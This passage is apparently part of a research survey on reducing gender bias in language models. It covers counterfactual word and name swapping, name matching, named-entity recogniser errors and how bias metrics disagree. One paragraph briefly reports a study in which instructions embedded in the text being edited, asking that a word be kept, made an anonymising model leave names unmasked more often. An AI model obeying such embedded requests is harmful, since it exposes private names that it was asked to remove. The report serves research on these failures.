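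Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) combine a word list with a rewriting model in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. Their method, Context-CDA, first swaps the listed words. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, then rephrases each sentence and adds context. The method uses several rephrasings of each sentence to estimate how uncertain the smaller model to be trained is about the sentence's meaning, and discards the most uncertain 30% of sentences. The smaller model then trains on the rest.

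The added context helped preserve fluency. On StereoSet, BERT ranked a meaningful word above a meaningless one 79.9% of the time before this training, 68.4% after ordinary CDA and 78.7% after Context-CDA. The share of stereotypical choices fell from 60.0% to 58.6% with CDA and 57.8% with Context-CDA. GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019, showed a similar pattern.

But we can't tell from these results how much of the change came from the swapped words, because Llama also added new material. Training BERT on sentences that Llama had expanded without any swap would be a useful control. The new material may contain stereotypes of its own. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examined sentences that language models had written for a test of logical inference. In these sentences, words such as "oven", "baking" and "sewing" tended to appear with female words, and "golf", "boxing"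 and "fighting" with male ones.

Rewriting models can also make errors that follow stereotypes. Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to swap the genders in fairy tales. It often left "father" unchanged and treated neutral words such as "pink" and "blue" as gendered. In one story the hero went to battle, but the model changed the plot so that the heroine who replaced him did not. In an example from Tokpo and Calders, a trained rewriting model changed the name Amy to Frank and also changed the person's degree from "Bachelor of Nursing" to "Master of Nursing".

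The problem has not disappeared with newer models. When Draelos gave ChatGPT the opening of *The Great Gatsby* in July 2026, it changed the gender of the narrator's dog but not of the "Finnish woman" who cooked breakfast. Draelos attributes this to gender bias, although a single missed swap could also be an ordinary oversight. If a model tends to skip swaps that go against a stereotype, the edited text will keep the associations that the researchers wanted to remove.

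Fluency scores do not reveal such errors, and unwanted changes can even improve the scores. Tokpo and Calders trained their rewriting model on the output of a list-based program after other models had replaced improbable words in it. On biographies, the model's rewrites had a perplexity of 59.7, almost the same as the 59.8 of the list-based program that also swapped names. On online comments, its rewrites had a perplexity of 92.8, below the 100.8 of the original comments, which contained many typing and grammar mistakes. The model had probably tidied the comments as well as changing their gendered words.

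A compromise is to use the language model for only part of the edit. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), a model only chooses the best replacement from a list of candidates. Chance and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo supply an opposite for each noun or pronoun missing from their list. One of the researchers compared 50 samples from each method and rated the quality of the swaps at 4.64 out of 5, against 4.08 for full rewriting. Grammar was rated lower, at 4.5 against 5.0 for full rewriting. The program had split "didn't" into two parts, and the model supplied "dida" as the opposite of "didn".

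Language models can also neutralise text. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to write neutral versions of gendered sentences, with instructions to preserve the meaning. This method carries the same risk of unrequested changes.

### Missing words and facts about sex

No list contains every gendered word. Tokpo and Calders found that the list from Hall Maudslay and colleagues lacked "himself" and "herself", so a biography of "Laura" became one of "Anthony", who taught "herself" some programming. Draelos added "perfume" to a word list after finding it unchanged in *The Great Gatsby*, although many researchers would call it a stereotyped word rather than a gendered one. Missing words can also distort measurements of the bias that remains after editing, because some of that bias may come from a "herself" that the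 program did not change rather than from subtler cues.

Even a complete list would not handle facts tied to sex. A swap turns "The nurse stopped work because she was pregnant" into a sentence about a pregnant "he". Thakur and colleagues give a similar example, "She needs to see a gynecologist", which their method does not recognise as an exception. When Qian and colleagues changed a person's gender, they left references to the body unchanged, partly to include transgender people. They report that such passages were rare.

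Researchers could instead skip these sentences, but "she" would then keep appearing near "pregnant", and near "nurse" if the pregnant person is a nurse. Or they could change more of the sentence. Draelos did this by hand in one scene, changing a man with shaving lather on his cheekbone to a woman with lather on her ankle. The new sentence makes sense to a modern reader, but it differs from the original in more than gender.

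Swapping weakens factual associations as well as stereotypes. *GKnow* (2026) therefore tests the two separately, treating the gender of "aunt" or "nun" as a fact and the gender that a model assigns to an occupation as a possible bias. Without separate tests, a model that had merely lost the gender of "aunt" could look less biased.

### Languages with gender agreement

In a language with grammatical gender, swapping a noun means changing the words that agree with it. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, use this Spanish sentence as an example:

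*El ingeniero alemán es muy experto.* (The German engineer is very skilled.)

Swapping only the noun gives the ungrammatical *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*. The article and both adjectives are still masculine, so most of the gender cues remain. The correct result is *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*.

Their program has four steps. It analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change, and writes the new forms. For the third step, it chooses the most probable set of grammatical tags, such as "masculine singular", using

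Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

Here m is the set of tags, T is the tree of grammatical links between words, and p gives each word's part of speech. The product runs over the links in T, each of which connects a word i to a word j and has a label ℓ, such as "adjective of". The factor φ favours keeping a word's original tag, and ψ favours tags that agree across a link. Once *ingeniero* becomes feminine, the masculine *el* no longer agrees with it. The penalty for disagreement outweighs the advantage of leaving *el* alone, so the program changes it to *la*. The adjectives change for the same reason, but *es* and *muy* stay the same because they have no gender. In Hebrew, verbs may have to change as well.

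The simpler of their two versions found 74% of the necessary tag changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, so it often left part of a sentence in the old gender. It has particular trouble with phrases such as "an engineer and a writer", because it has no coreference information to show that both nouns describe the same man rather than different people.

When Zmigrod and colleagues trained a Spanish language model on naively swapped text, it learned bad grammar. It assigned the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* a log-probability of −27.1, slightly higher than the −27.8 for the correct *El ingeniero bueno* ("the good engineer"). The model trained on unedited text assigned the ungrammatical phrase −32.2. The naive swap also failed to reduce the preference for the male engineer over the female one, which was 3.71 in log-probability with unedited text, 3.85 with the naive swap and 1.96 with the agreement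 program. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, the program reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

Neutralisation is harder still in these languages because there may be no neutral article or adjective. *GeNRe* (2025) neutralises French text by replacing nouns for the members of a group with a collective noun, as in *la police* for *les policiers* ("the police officers"). *Police* is grammatically feminine, but this doesn't indicate the officers' gender. The method works only for groups that have a collective noun. A language model could rewrite other sentences, but it may introduce masculine forms. According to *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), models consistently use masculine nouns for people in general when they answer everyday requests.

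## Editing names

In "Mary Lopez said she was late", the name still signals a woman after "she" is made neutral, so researchers often edit names too. This is harder than editing gendered words because there are far more names. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found 497,583 different first names in Florida's voter register alone.

### Five replacements for a name

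The table shows the main options on an invented passage. Only the names change.

| Replacement | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Mary Lopez rang John Reed. Lopez said she was late. |
| Consistent placeholder | E1 E2 rang E3 E4. E2 said she was late. |
| Initial with a surname | K. Marsh rang T. Olsen. Marsh said she was late. |
| Random name | Helen Marsh rang Peter Olsen. Marsh said she was late. |
| Name used for any gender | Alex Lopez rang Taylor Reed. Lopez said she was late. |
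| Matched name of the other gender | James Lopez rang Linda Reed. Lopez said she was late. |

Zhao and colleagues used placeholders in the text they trained coreference systems on. They used a named-entity recogniser to find the names of people, places and organisations, then replaced each word of a name with a code. A word keeps its code throughout a document, so the second "E2" in the table still refers to Lopez. This removes nearly everything that a name conveys, including ethnicity and anything the model has learned about a famous person. It also makes pronouns easier to swap. After a swap, "John went to her house" suggests that the house is someone else's, but "E1 went to her house" can still mean E1's own.

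But the remaining pronouns can give the placeholders a gender. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people mentioned with a gendered pronoun in their training text were male. Codes such as "E1" would therefore appear mostly near "he" in the masked text, and a model trained on it might treat them much like men's names.

Cao and Daumé replaced names with a random initial and surname, so "Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt" became "M. Booth". The new name hides the person's gender and still looks like a name. But a random surname may signal a different ethnicity from the original. The edit can also hide family ties, as it did for Bobbitt and her brother, US president Lyndon B. Johnson, who became "T. Schneider" in the same passage.

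Replacing a name with a random full name hides the person's identity but can preserve their gender. *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training* (2019) draws first names from separate male and female lists and surnames from the US census. It uses each name only once and excludes names that appear in the training text, so a model can't rely on what it has memorised about them. Replacing "Mary" with another woman's name is a useful control in a gender experiment. If this changes the bias gap as much as replacing "Mary" with a man's name does, the change probably has little to do with gender. Drawing names without regard to gender, as Webster and colleagues did, breaks the link between names and contexts, but it also gives some people names that don't match their pronouns, such as a James whom the text calls "she".

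One way to try to neutralise a text is to replace gendered names with names used for any gender. The instructions to the rewriting model in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* suggest "Alex" and "Taylor" in place of names such as "Mary" and "John". But researchers have no agreed definition of a neutral name, and many such names drift towards one gender over time. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a name as neutral if less than 95% of the people who have it share a gender, so a name can be neutral even if 94% of those people are women.

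Models may also treat a neutral name as male or female. In *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024), most of the models classified over 80% of male and female names correctly but under 40% of neutral ones, even though "neutral" was one of the possible answers. Replacing "Mary" with "Taylor" may therefore weaken the signal of gender without removing it.

The last option, replacing a name with a matched name of the other gender, reverses the gender signal. If the pronouns stay the same, the text contradicts itself, as in "James Lopez … said she was late". Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore exchange names and gendered words together, which keeps the text coherent but mixes the effects of the two edits. Exchanging only the names can separate these effects, but a model trained on the resulting text learns that men's names go with "she", which could change how it interprets pronouns.

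### How to match names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues call their procedure the Names Intervention. It uses records from the US Social Security Administration, which show how many boys and girls received each first name. For each name, let p be the number of people of its more common gender and s the number of people of the other gender. James has a large p and a tiny s, while Taylor has a substantial s. The program then pairs each man's name i with a woman's name π(i) so as to minimise the total distance

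Σᵢ √[(pᵢ − p_π(i))² + (sᵢ − s_π(i))²]

Names that are close on this measure are similar both in popularity and in how strongly they belong to one gender. Here are four names with invented counts, in thousands:

| Name | More common gender | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | Male | 500 | 2 |
| Jordan | Male | 370 | 150 |
| Mary | Female | 400 | 1 |
| Taylor | Female | 480 | 160 |

A program that compared only p would pair James with Taylor (500 and 480) and Jordan with Mary (370 and 400). This would cause trouble whenever a text mentions a man called Taylor. The program would turn "Taylor said he was late" into "James said she was late", which has a man's name and the wrong pronoun. Using both counts gives these distances:

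| | Mary | Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| James | 100.0 | 159.3 |
| Jordan | 152.0 | 110.5 |

The program pairs James with Mary and Jordan with Taylor because this gives a lower total (210.5) than the alternative (311.3). "Taylor said he was late" now becomes "Jordan said she was late", which is fine because many women are called Jordan.

Four names, two of each gender, can be paired in only two ways. Hall Maudslay and colleagues matched the 2,500 most common names of each gender, and the number of possible pairings has more than 7,000 digits. They used the Hungarian method, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. The method can subtract the same number from a whole row of the table without changing which pairing is best, because every pairing uses exactly one distance from each row, so every total falls by the same amount.

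In the example, subtracting 100.0 from James's row leaves 0 and 59.3, and subtracting 110.5 from Jordan's row leaves 41.5 and 0. The zeros are in different rows and columns, so they form a complete pairing, and no pairing can total less than zero. In larger tables, the method also adjusts the columns and repeats these steps until the zeros form a complete pairing.

A name's popularity matters because swapping two names moves each into the other's contexts. Suppose "James" appears 1,000 times in a training text, mostly in passages about engineering and business, and "Sybil" appears 10 times. If the program swaps the two names in a random half of the documents, each will appear about 505 times. About 500 of the uses of "Sybil" will come from passages that were originally about James, so "Sybil" becomes another name associated with engineering and business and hardly ever appears in passages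 that were originally about women. If the program instead swaps "James" with "Mary", which appears 900 times, each name will appear about 950 times, with 500 uses from James's passages and 450 from Mary's.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has limits. The records are American and don't cover nicknames, and strict pairs leave out people who are neither men nor women. The records also count people rather than mentions in text. "Hillary" is probably far more common in news articles than in birth records, so a pair that matches well in the records can match badly in the training text. Even so, exchanging names this way reduced indirect bias in word embeddings more than swapping only gendered words.

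### Errors in finding and replacing names

Many names are also ordinary words. A program that looks up every word in a list of names and ignores capital letters will mistake "rose" in "prices rose" for a woman's name and "rob" in "they rob banks" for a man's. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give "Amber", "Rose" and "Mark" as examples and use a recogniser to decide from the context whether a word is a name. Recognisers make mistakes too. *PRvL* (2025), a study of language models that remove personal details from text, reports that some models mask harmless words because the words are capitalised or rare. In one example, a model masked the date of an email but left the sender's name, "Jordan".

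In gender experiments, missing a name is more serious than masking a verb, because recognisers have tended to miss women's names more often than men's. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019) tested five recognisers on 139 years of US baby names, in sentences such as "Charlotte is a person". With each name weighted by its popularity, all five had higher error rates for women's names. One recogniser, Flair, labelled "Charlotte", "Sofia" and "Victoria" as places.

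The training data may be partly responsible. Women's names make up 62% of the distinct names in the census, but only 42% of the census names that appeared in two collections commonly used to train recognisers.

A recogniser can bias the edited text if it misses one gender's names more often than the other's. Suppose a text contains 1,000 women's names and 1,000 men's names, and the recogniser misses 15% of the women's names and 10% of the men's. The masked text then still contains 150 women's names and 100 men's names. A model can learn from these names, and what it learns will appear in the results as residual bias.

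Newer recognisers have the same problem. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) masked names throughout the text they used to train a set of models. They used a more recent Flair recogniser and estimated from a sample of 50 documents that it missed 10–13% of the names. They suspect that most of the missed names are rare.

Large language models can find names too. *What is in a name?* (2025) used Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this, because language models had been more accurate than recognisers in early tests. But language models have trouble with unusual names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. Twelve language models found 20–40% fewer of these names than of popular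 American ones. One model did not recognise "Italys" as a woman's name even though the text called her "she". Newer models generally found more of the names but did not make fewer false identifications.

A language model may also follow instructions in the text it is editing. Pham and colleagues tested this by using text with requests to leave a particular word unchanged. In Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with Claude, combining an ambiguous name with such a request made the name up to four times as likely to be left in. A collection of web pages or chat logs will contain many such requests.

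Replacing the names of famous people causes another kind of error. When Cao and Daumé replaced Lyndon B. Johnson's name, the passage described T. Schneider as the 36th president of the United States. A model trained on many such passages learns false facts. A model that has already learned who the 36th president was can infer that Schneider is a man, so the edit does not fully hide his gender. Cohen and colleagues point out that descriptions can identify people even when placeholders replace every name.

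Language models can also associate a first name with a famous person. *You are grounded!* (2020) had language models continue sentences that began with a name and "is a", then used a classifier to predict the name from the continuation. For one model, the classifier scored 0.93 for "Donald" and 0.92 for "Hillary", where 1 is perfect. Replacing "Donald" with a woman's name therefore removes associations with a particular man as well as with men in general.

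Replacing names with placeholders avoids creating false facts because it removes the facts. Cohen and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary text, and it correctly answered 34.7% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge. The same model trained on masked text correctly answered 3.9%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because they masked the names in the questions too. They also masked the names of places and organisations, so the result does not show how much knowledge a model would lose if only people's names were masked.

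The program must also recognise when two mentions refer to the same person. If it changes "Mary Lopez" to "James Lopez" but leaves "Mary" in the next paragraph, the text appears to describe two people. Cohen and colleagues did not try to link different forms of a name, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally received different placeholders.

*Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training* avoids this by using text in which people have already marked which mentions refer to the same person. The program finds the longest form of each person's name and, if it is a single word, treats it as a surname. Otherwise it replaces the first word with a new first name and the last word with a new surname. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) also handles full names, first names and surnames separately. Its measurements of gender bias were similar whether or not the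 program also changed surnames, which suggests that surnames mattered little in that test.

Most training text doesn't mark which words refer to the same person, so a coreference program has to identify them. *BiasFinder* (2021) notes that these programs sometimes split the mentions of one person into two groups, so it uses only texts in which the program finds a single person. This prevents many errors but excludes passages about more than one person, such as a male doctor speaking to a female nurse, which may contain some of the strongest stereotypes.

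Finally, codes such as "E1" may be unfamiliar to a model. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training their models from scratch on masked text and making each placeholder a single token. Researchers who edit the input to a finished model can't do that. Liu (2019), in *Anonymized BERT*, instead used a small set of common first names as placeholders. BERT recognised them as names more easily, and they took up fewer tokens. In a coreference test, the new names lowered the system's error by 0.04. Its final error was 0.19. But most common first names have a gender, so this method gives everyone a similar gender signal rather than removing it.

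### What else a name signals

Parents choose names that fit their time, language, religion and social position, so a name carries information about all of these. In Germany, for example, people associate "Kevin" with a lower social class, and in South India many names indicate caste. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) collects these and other examples. Replacing "Mary" with "Jamal" would change the apparent gender and ethnicity together, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from either.

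Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the new name from the same group. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested how models judge the urgency of emergency patients. When the researchers changed a patient's gender, they took the new name from a list for the same race. The new name also needs to match the original in age and popularity. Matching on popularity across more than a century of records, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues did, can still pair a name from the 1920s with one from the 1990s.

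*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, October 2026) estimates several of these effects at once. The study showed models two names and asked which fitted better in a sentence such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". The 30 sentences contained no gendered words, and the names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. In half of the rounds, the two names differed only in decade, and in the other half, only in gender. Each model completed 2,000 rounds of 30 sentences, giving 300,000 responses across all models.

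The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, all small open-weight models from 2024. The paper is also inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma it tested, so the model names below are those in its results. The figures are odds ratios, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model. Each is the factor by which the odds of choosing the second name change when the name with the given attribute moves from first to second place. A figure below 1 means that the attribute makes a name less likely to be chosen.

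| Model | Male | Older | More popular | More typical of white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.65 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.45 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

All five models favoured women's names, and gender had the largest effect in all but Phi-3.5 Mini, where age and popularity had larger effects. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that the models also prefer names typical of white people, but this effect was small and went slightly the other way in Llama and Gemma.

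The order of the names mattered more than any of these attributes. The odds of choosing the first name over the second ranged from about 2.5 to 1 in Llama to 22 to 1 in Phi-3.5 Mini. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, so the order effect should not have created a false preference for one gender.

The preference for older names is partly reasonable. Several of the sentences concern retirement savings, taxes or a 20th school reunion, and someone born in the 1980s is more likely to fit them than someone born in the 2010s. The gender preference is harder to explain this way, although it also varied with the sentence. For example, models chose women's names more often than usual for "_ recently got in a fight with a spouse".

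The results support the warning against replacing "James" with "Sybil". The swap makes the name less popular as well as female, and in most of these models those two changes push the choice in opposite directions, so the measured effect of gender would be too small. However, the forced choice between two names is artificial, and the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other tasks.

Names can also differ in their number of tokens, which readers don't see. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models often process "Emily" as one token but "Emilee" as two. They examined 12 tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens for a model. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 49.8% of men's names but only 25.7% of women's were a single token in at least one tokeniser. After they adjusted for frequency, length and ethnicity, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for men's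 names. Replacing a man's name with a woman's will therefore often change the number of tokens.

It is unclear how much the number of tokens in a name matters. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 200 pairs of names similar in gender, ethnicity, frequency and length. One name in each pair was a single token, and the other was two or three. The models' internal estimates of qualities such as competence differed systematically between single-token and multi-token names. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the number of tokens caused this, since the names may also have differed in how often the models had seen them. Bhetwal and colleagues found no relation between the number of tokens and the names that models chose. A simple precaution, which *GKnow* takes, is to pick a name of the other gender with the same number of tokens.

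### Whether a name can stand for a gender

All of these methods except the placeholder and the initial require someone to decide which gender a name belongs to. Gautam and colleagues argue that this is often invalid and can be harmful. Parents choose a person's name, or the person chooses one later, and it may not match the person's gender. The only way to know how often it doesn't match is to ask people. Gautam and colleagues cite a test on nearly 20,000 authors who had reported their own gender and ethnicity. Tools that guessed these from names were wrong between 4.6% and 86% of the time, and up to 100% for some groups.

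Ambiguous names make the problem worse. If 60% of people called Miaoran are women, a tool that labels everyone with that name as female will be wrong about the other 40%. Leaving out ambiguous names avoids this error but removes some groups from the data more than others. Many Chinese names, for example, lose their association with gender when written in the Latin alphabet. The errors affect transgender and non-binary people most, which Gautam and colleagues consider an ethical objection as well as a statistical one.

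In the same paper, Gautam and colleagues offer a defense of experiments like those described here by distinguishing between studying people through their names and studying the names themselves. They consider it acceptable to show that a model associates "Marius" with "he", since this is a fact about the model and assumes nothing about anyone called Marius. They are more doubtful about experiments with imaginary people whose names researchers assume to be exclusively female, because such experiments reinforce the idea that names reveal gender. They reject conclusions about real people based on names alone.

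Gautam's doctoral thesis, *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (2026), extends the criticism to pronouns, which also do not always match a person's gender. A difference in how a model handles "he" and "she" is therefore evidence about how it treats those words, and only indirectly about how it treats men and women.

The reply works well for test sentences about invented people. Training text is harder, because it mentions real people and a program has to choose a replacement for each name. "Andrea" is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany and the United States. A program that relies on American records would turn "Andrea said he was late", about an Italian man, into something like "Andrew said she was late". These experiments depend on the model's own association between names and genders, which researchers can measure by checking which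 pronoun the original model predicts after each name. They can then match names on that result instead of relying only on birth records.

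## Measuring a change in bias

After researchers edit a training text and retrain a model on it, they must test whether the model's bias has changed. The WinoBias gap covers only occupations, and the original WinoBias test needs a system that can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Other tests directly use the probabilities that a language model gives to words.

### From probabilities to a score

For *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), paid online workers in the United States wrote 1,508 pairs of sentences, 262 of them about gender. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group. For example, one sentence is "It was a very important discovery, one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other has "male" instead of "female".

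The test was designed for models such as BERT that predict hidden words. A program hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and records how probable the model finds that word given the rest of the sentence. It then adds up the logarithms:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | the rest of S)

The uᵢ are the shared tokens. If the "female" sentence scores higher, the result counts as stereotypical. The bias score is the percentage of pairs with this result, so an unbiased model gets 50. BERT got 58.0 on the gender pairs.

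The program never hides "female" or "male", so a model can't favour a sentence merely because its group word is more common. This matters when an edit changes how common gendered words are. But Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to do the same for models that predict only the next word. For those models, Biderman and colleagues compared the perplexity of the two whole sentences, including the group words. Replacing "he" with "she" in the training text can then make every sentence with "she" more probable, which can move the score even if no stereotype has changed.

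*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group the same and changes what the sentence says about it. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (meaningless). BERT assigns each option a probability of filling the blank. For GPT-2, Nadeem and colleagues insert each option and compare the completed sentences' average log-probability per token.

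The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The language-modelling score, lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. A third score combines them:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

On the full test, which also covers race, religion and professions, the smaller version of BERT had an lms of 85.4 and an ss of 58.3, so its icat was 85.4 × 41.7 / 50 = 71.2. The icat score is a poor measure of a change in bias because it also depends on lms. If ss stays at 60 while lms rises from 80 to 90, icat rises from 64 to 72, even though the model is just as stereotyped as before.

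A model may also prefer "soft" to "determined" because "soft" is the more common word. Editing pronouns hardly changes how common either word is, so comparing scores before and after the edit removes much of this effect. But if the difference in frequency is large enough, the model will choose "soft" regardless of what it has learned about girls, and the item can't show a change in bias.

Both tests detect only stereotypes that someone wrote down in advance. In DisCo, the fill-in-the-blank test that Webster and colleagues used to compare names with gendered nouns, the model supplies the words. A program inserts many names into templates such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college", using names that belong to one gender more than 80% of the time in US records. It records the model's three most probable words for the blank and uses a chi-squared test to check whether each word comes up more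 often for one gender's names. Words that differed significantly included "art" and "music". The score is the number of such words, averaged over the templates. When Webster and colleagues sorted the names into random groups instead, the score was never above 0.1, so chance does not explain scores of 3 or 4.

Because DisCo counts words that pass a threshold, a small change can look large. Suppose a researcher tests 100 names of each gender, and "art" is among the top three answers for 60 women's names and 30 men's names. The chi-squared statistic is 18.2. If the researcher corrects for 1,000 such tests, the threshold is about 16.4, so "art" counts. If an edit raises the number of men's names to 35, the statistic drops to 12.5 and "art" no longer counts, although the difference has only shrunk from 30 names to 25.

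WinoBias also has to be adapted for models that only continue text. Biderman and colleagues gave the model a sentence, such as one in which a mover greets a librarian and asks where to find the books. They then asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian" and took the more probable answer. They used only the stereotypical half of WinoBias, so a score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun and 0.5 means no bias.

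This measure differs from the bias gap. Nothing in the sentence indicates the librarian's gender, so the question tests which pronoun the model associates with librarians rather than whether it can work out who a pronoun refers to. The score can mislead after a one-way edit. If half the stereotypical answers are "her", a model that has learned to produce "her" every time will score 0.5 and appear unbiased. Separate scores for male and female occupations would reveal this.

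### Bias between words that are not gendered

"Nurse" can lose its direct link to "she" and remain close to other words that readers associate with women. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested for this in word embeddings. They studied two methods that reduce bias by changing the embeddings rather than the text. Both methods measure the bias of a word w by how far its vector points from "she" towards "he":

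bias(w) = w · (he − she)

In an invented example of what can go wrong, each word has two numbers. The first is its position between "she" and "he", and the second reflects the other words it appears with.

| Word | Before | After removing the first number |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| receptionist | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| mechanic | (3, −4) | (0, −4) |

By the formula, none of the three words is biased now. But "nurse" is still 1 unit from "receptionist" and 8 from "mechanic", so anyone who knew that receptionists were stereotypically female could guess that nurses were too.

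For the clustering test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embeddings, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by meaning. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the debiased vectors into two groups without any information about gender. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other, compared with about 50% for random sorting and 99.9% and 100% before debiasing. After debiasing, "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

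Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied the test to embeddings trained on edited text. CDS with matched names reduced cluster purity, which measures how well the clusters match gender, by 58% in news text and 39% in Wikipedia. But a program trained on 1,000 of the originally biased words in the Wikipedia embeddings could still guess the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

Not all such clusters are evidence of bias. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" are both stereotypically male but may be close simply because engineers work on cars. An edit that removed every link of this kind would also remove ordinary knowledge.

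They therefore also checked that the embeddings kept useful information about gender, using 506 analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". Embeddings trained on news text got 9.3% of these wrong before debiasing and at least 27.1% wrong after the vector-based method that Gonen and Goldberg had criticised. Editing the text lowered the error rate slightly. The check is less suitable for neutralisation, because a model can't complete the analogy if every "niece" in its training text has been replaced with a neutral word.

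### How far the tests can be trusted

Some of the items in the original CrowS-Pairs are flawed. Nangia and colleagues found 23 pairs that did not isolate a stereotype, such as "Women are not hunters" paired with "Men are hunters". They also had new workers check 100 items each from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and the workers accepted 80 from CrowS-Pairs and 62 from StereoSet. In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues listed 22 kinds of flaw in such tests, and in 2022 Névéol and colleagues published a corrected version of the English CrowS-Pairs. Biderman and colleagues used the corrected version, but their scores still fluctuated during training, and they could not tell whether the model or the test was responsible.

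The small number of gender pairs is also a problem. Thakur and colleagues achieved a 2.7-point improvement with ten training examples, which amounts to about seven of the 262 pairs.

Researchers often assume that a model with weaker stereotypical associations between words will be less biased in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They measured association with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male words are closer than female words to career words. They varied the bias by either adjusting the embeddings directly or removing up to 5% of the training text. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduced the bias, and removing ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" increased it. They then measured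 bias in coreference resolution and hate speech detection systems that used the embeddings.

No correlation held across all conditions. The clearest was a moderate one for coreference, but it appeared with only one of the two kinds of embedding. For hate speech in Spanish, no condition showed a positive correlation for gender.

Part of the disagreement came from a mismatch in vocabulary. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests themselves. The correlation with WinoBias was then moderate to high, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero had a gap of about 10 points on WinoBias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) similarly found that results depended on the test data. A measure of bias inside a model correlated strongly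 with bias in an application when both used the same dataset, but not when the internal measure used WinoBias (r² = 0.025). The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an internal bias score can still change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

Even tests of the same type can rank models differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs on 19 versions of BERT and related models, many of which other researchers had debiased. The two tests ranked the models in only loosely similar orders, with a correlation of 0.325. The correlation rose to 0.447 after Zakizadeh and Pilehvar repaired or removed flawed items and made every pair a gender swap.

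The remaining disagreement came partly from the subject matter. Roles and behaviours, which include occupations, made up 53.5% of the gender items in CrowS-Pairs but 22.0% of those in StereoSet. Giving equal weight to personality, attitudes, roles and physical characteristics raised the correlation to 0.667. Within single categories, the tests agreed best on personality (0.787) and worst on roles and behaviours (0.303). The low agreement on roles and behaviours complicates research on the sources of bias, because much of that research is about occupations.

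Whether an edit seems to work can depend on the test. In the same study, further training on gender-swapped text lowered the smaller BERT's bias score from 60.9 to 54.3 on the balanced CrowS-Pairs but raised it from 61.0 to 62.1 on the balanced StereoSet.

### Controls for a source experiment

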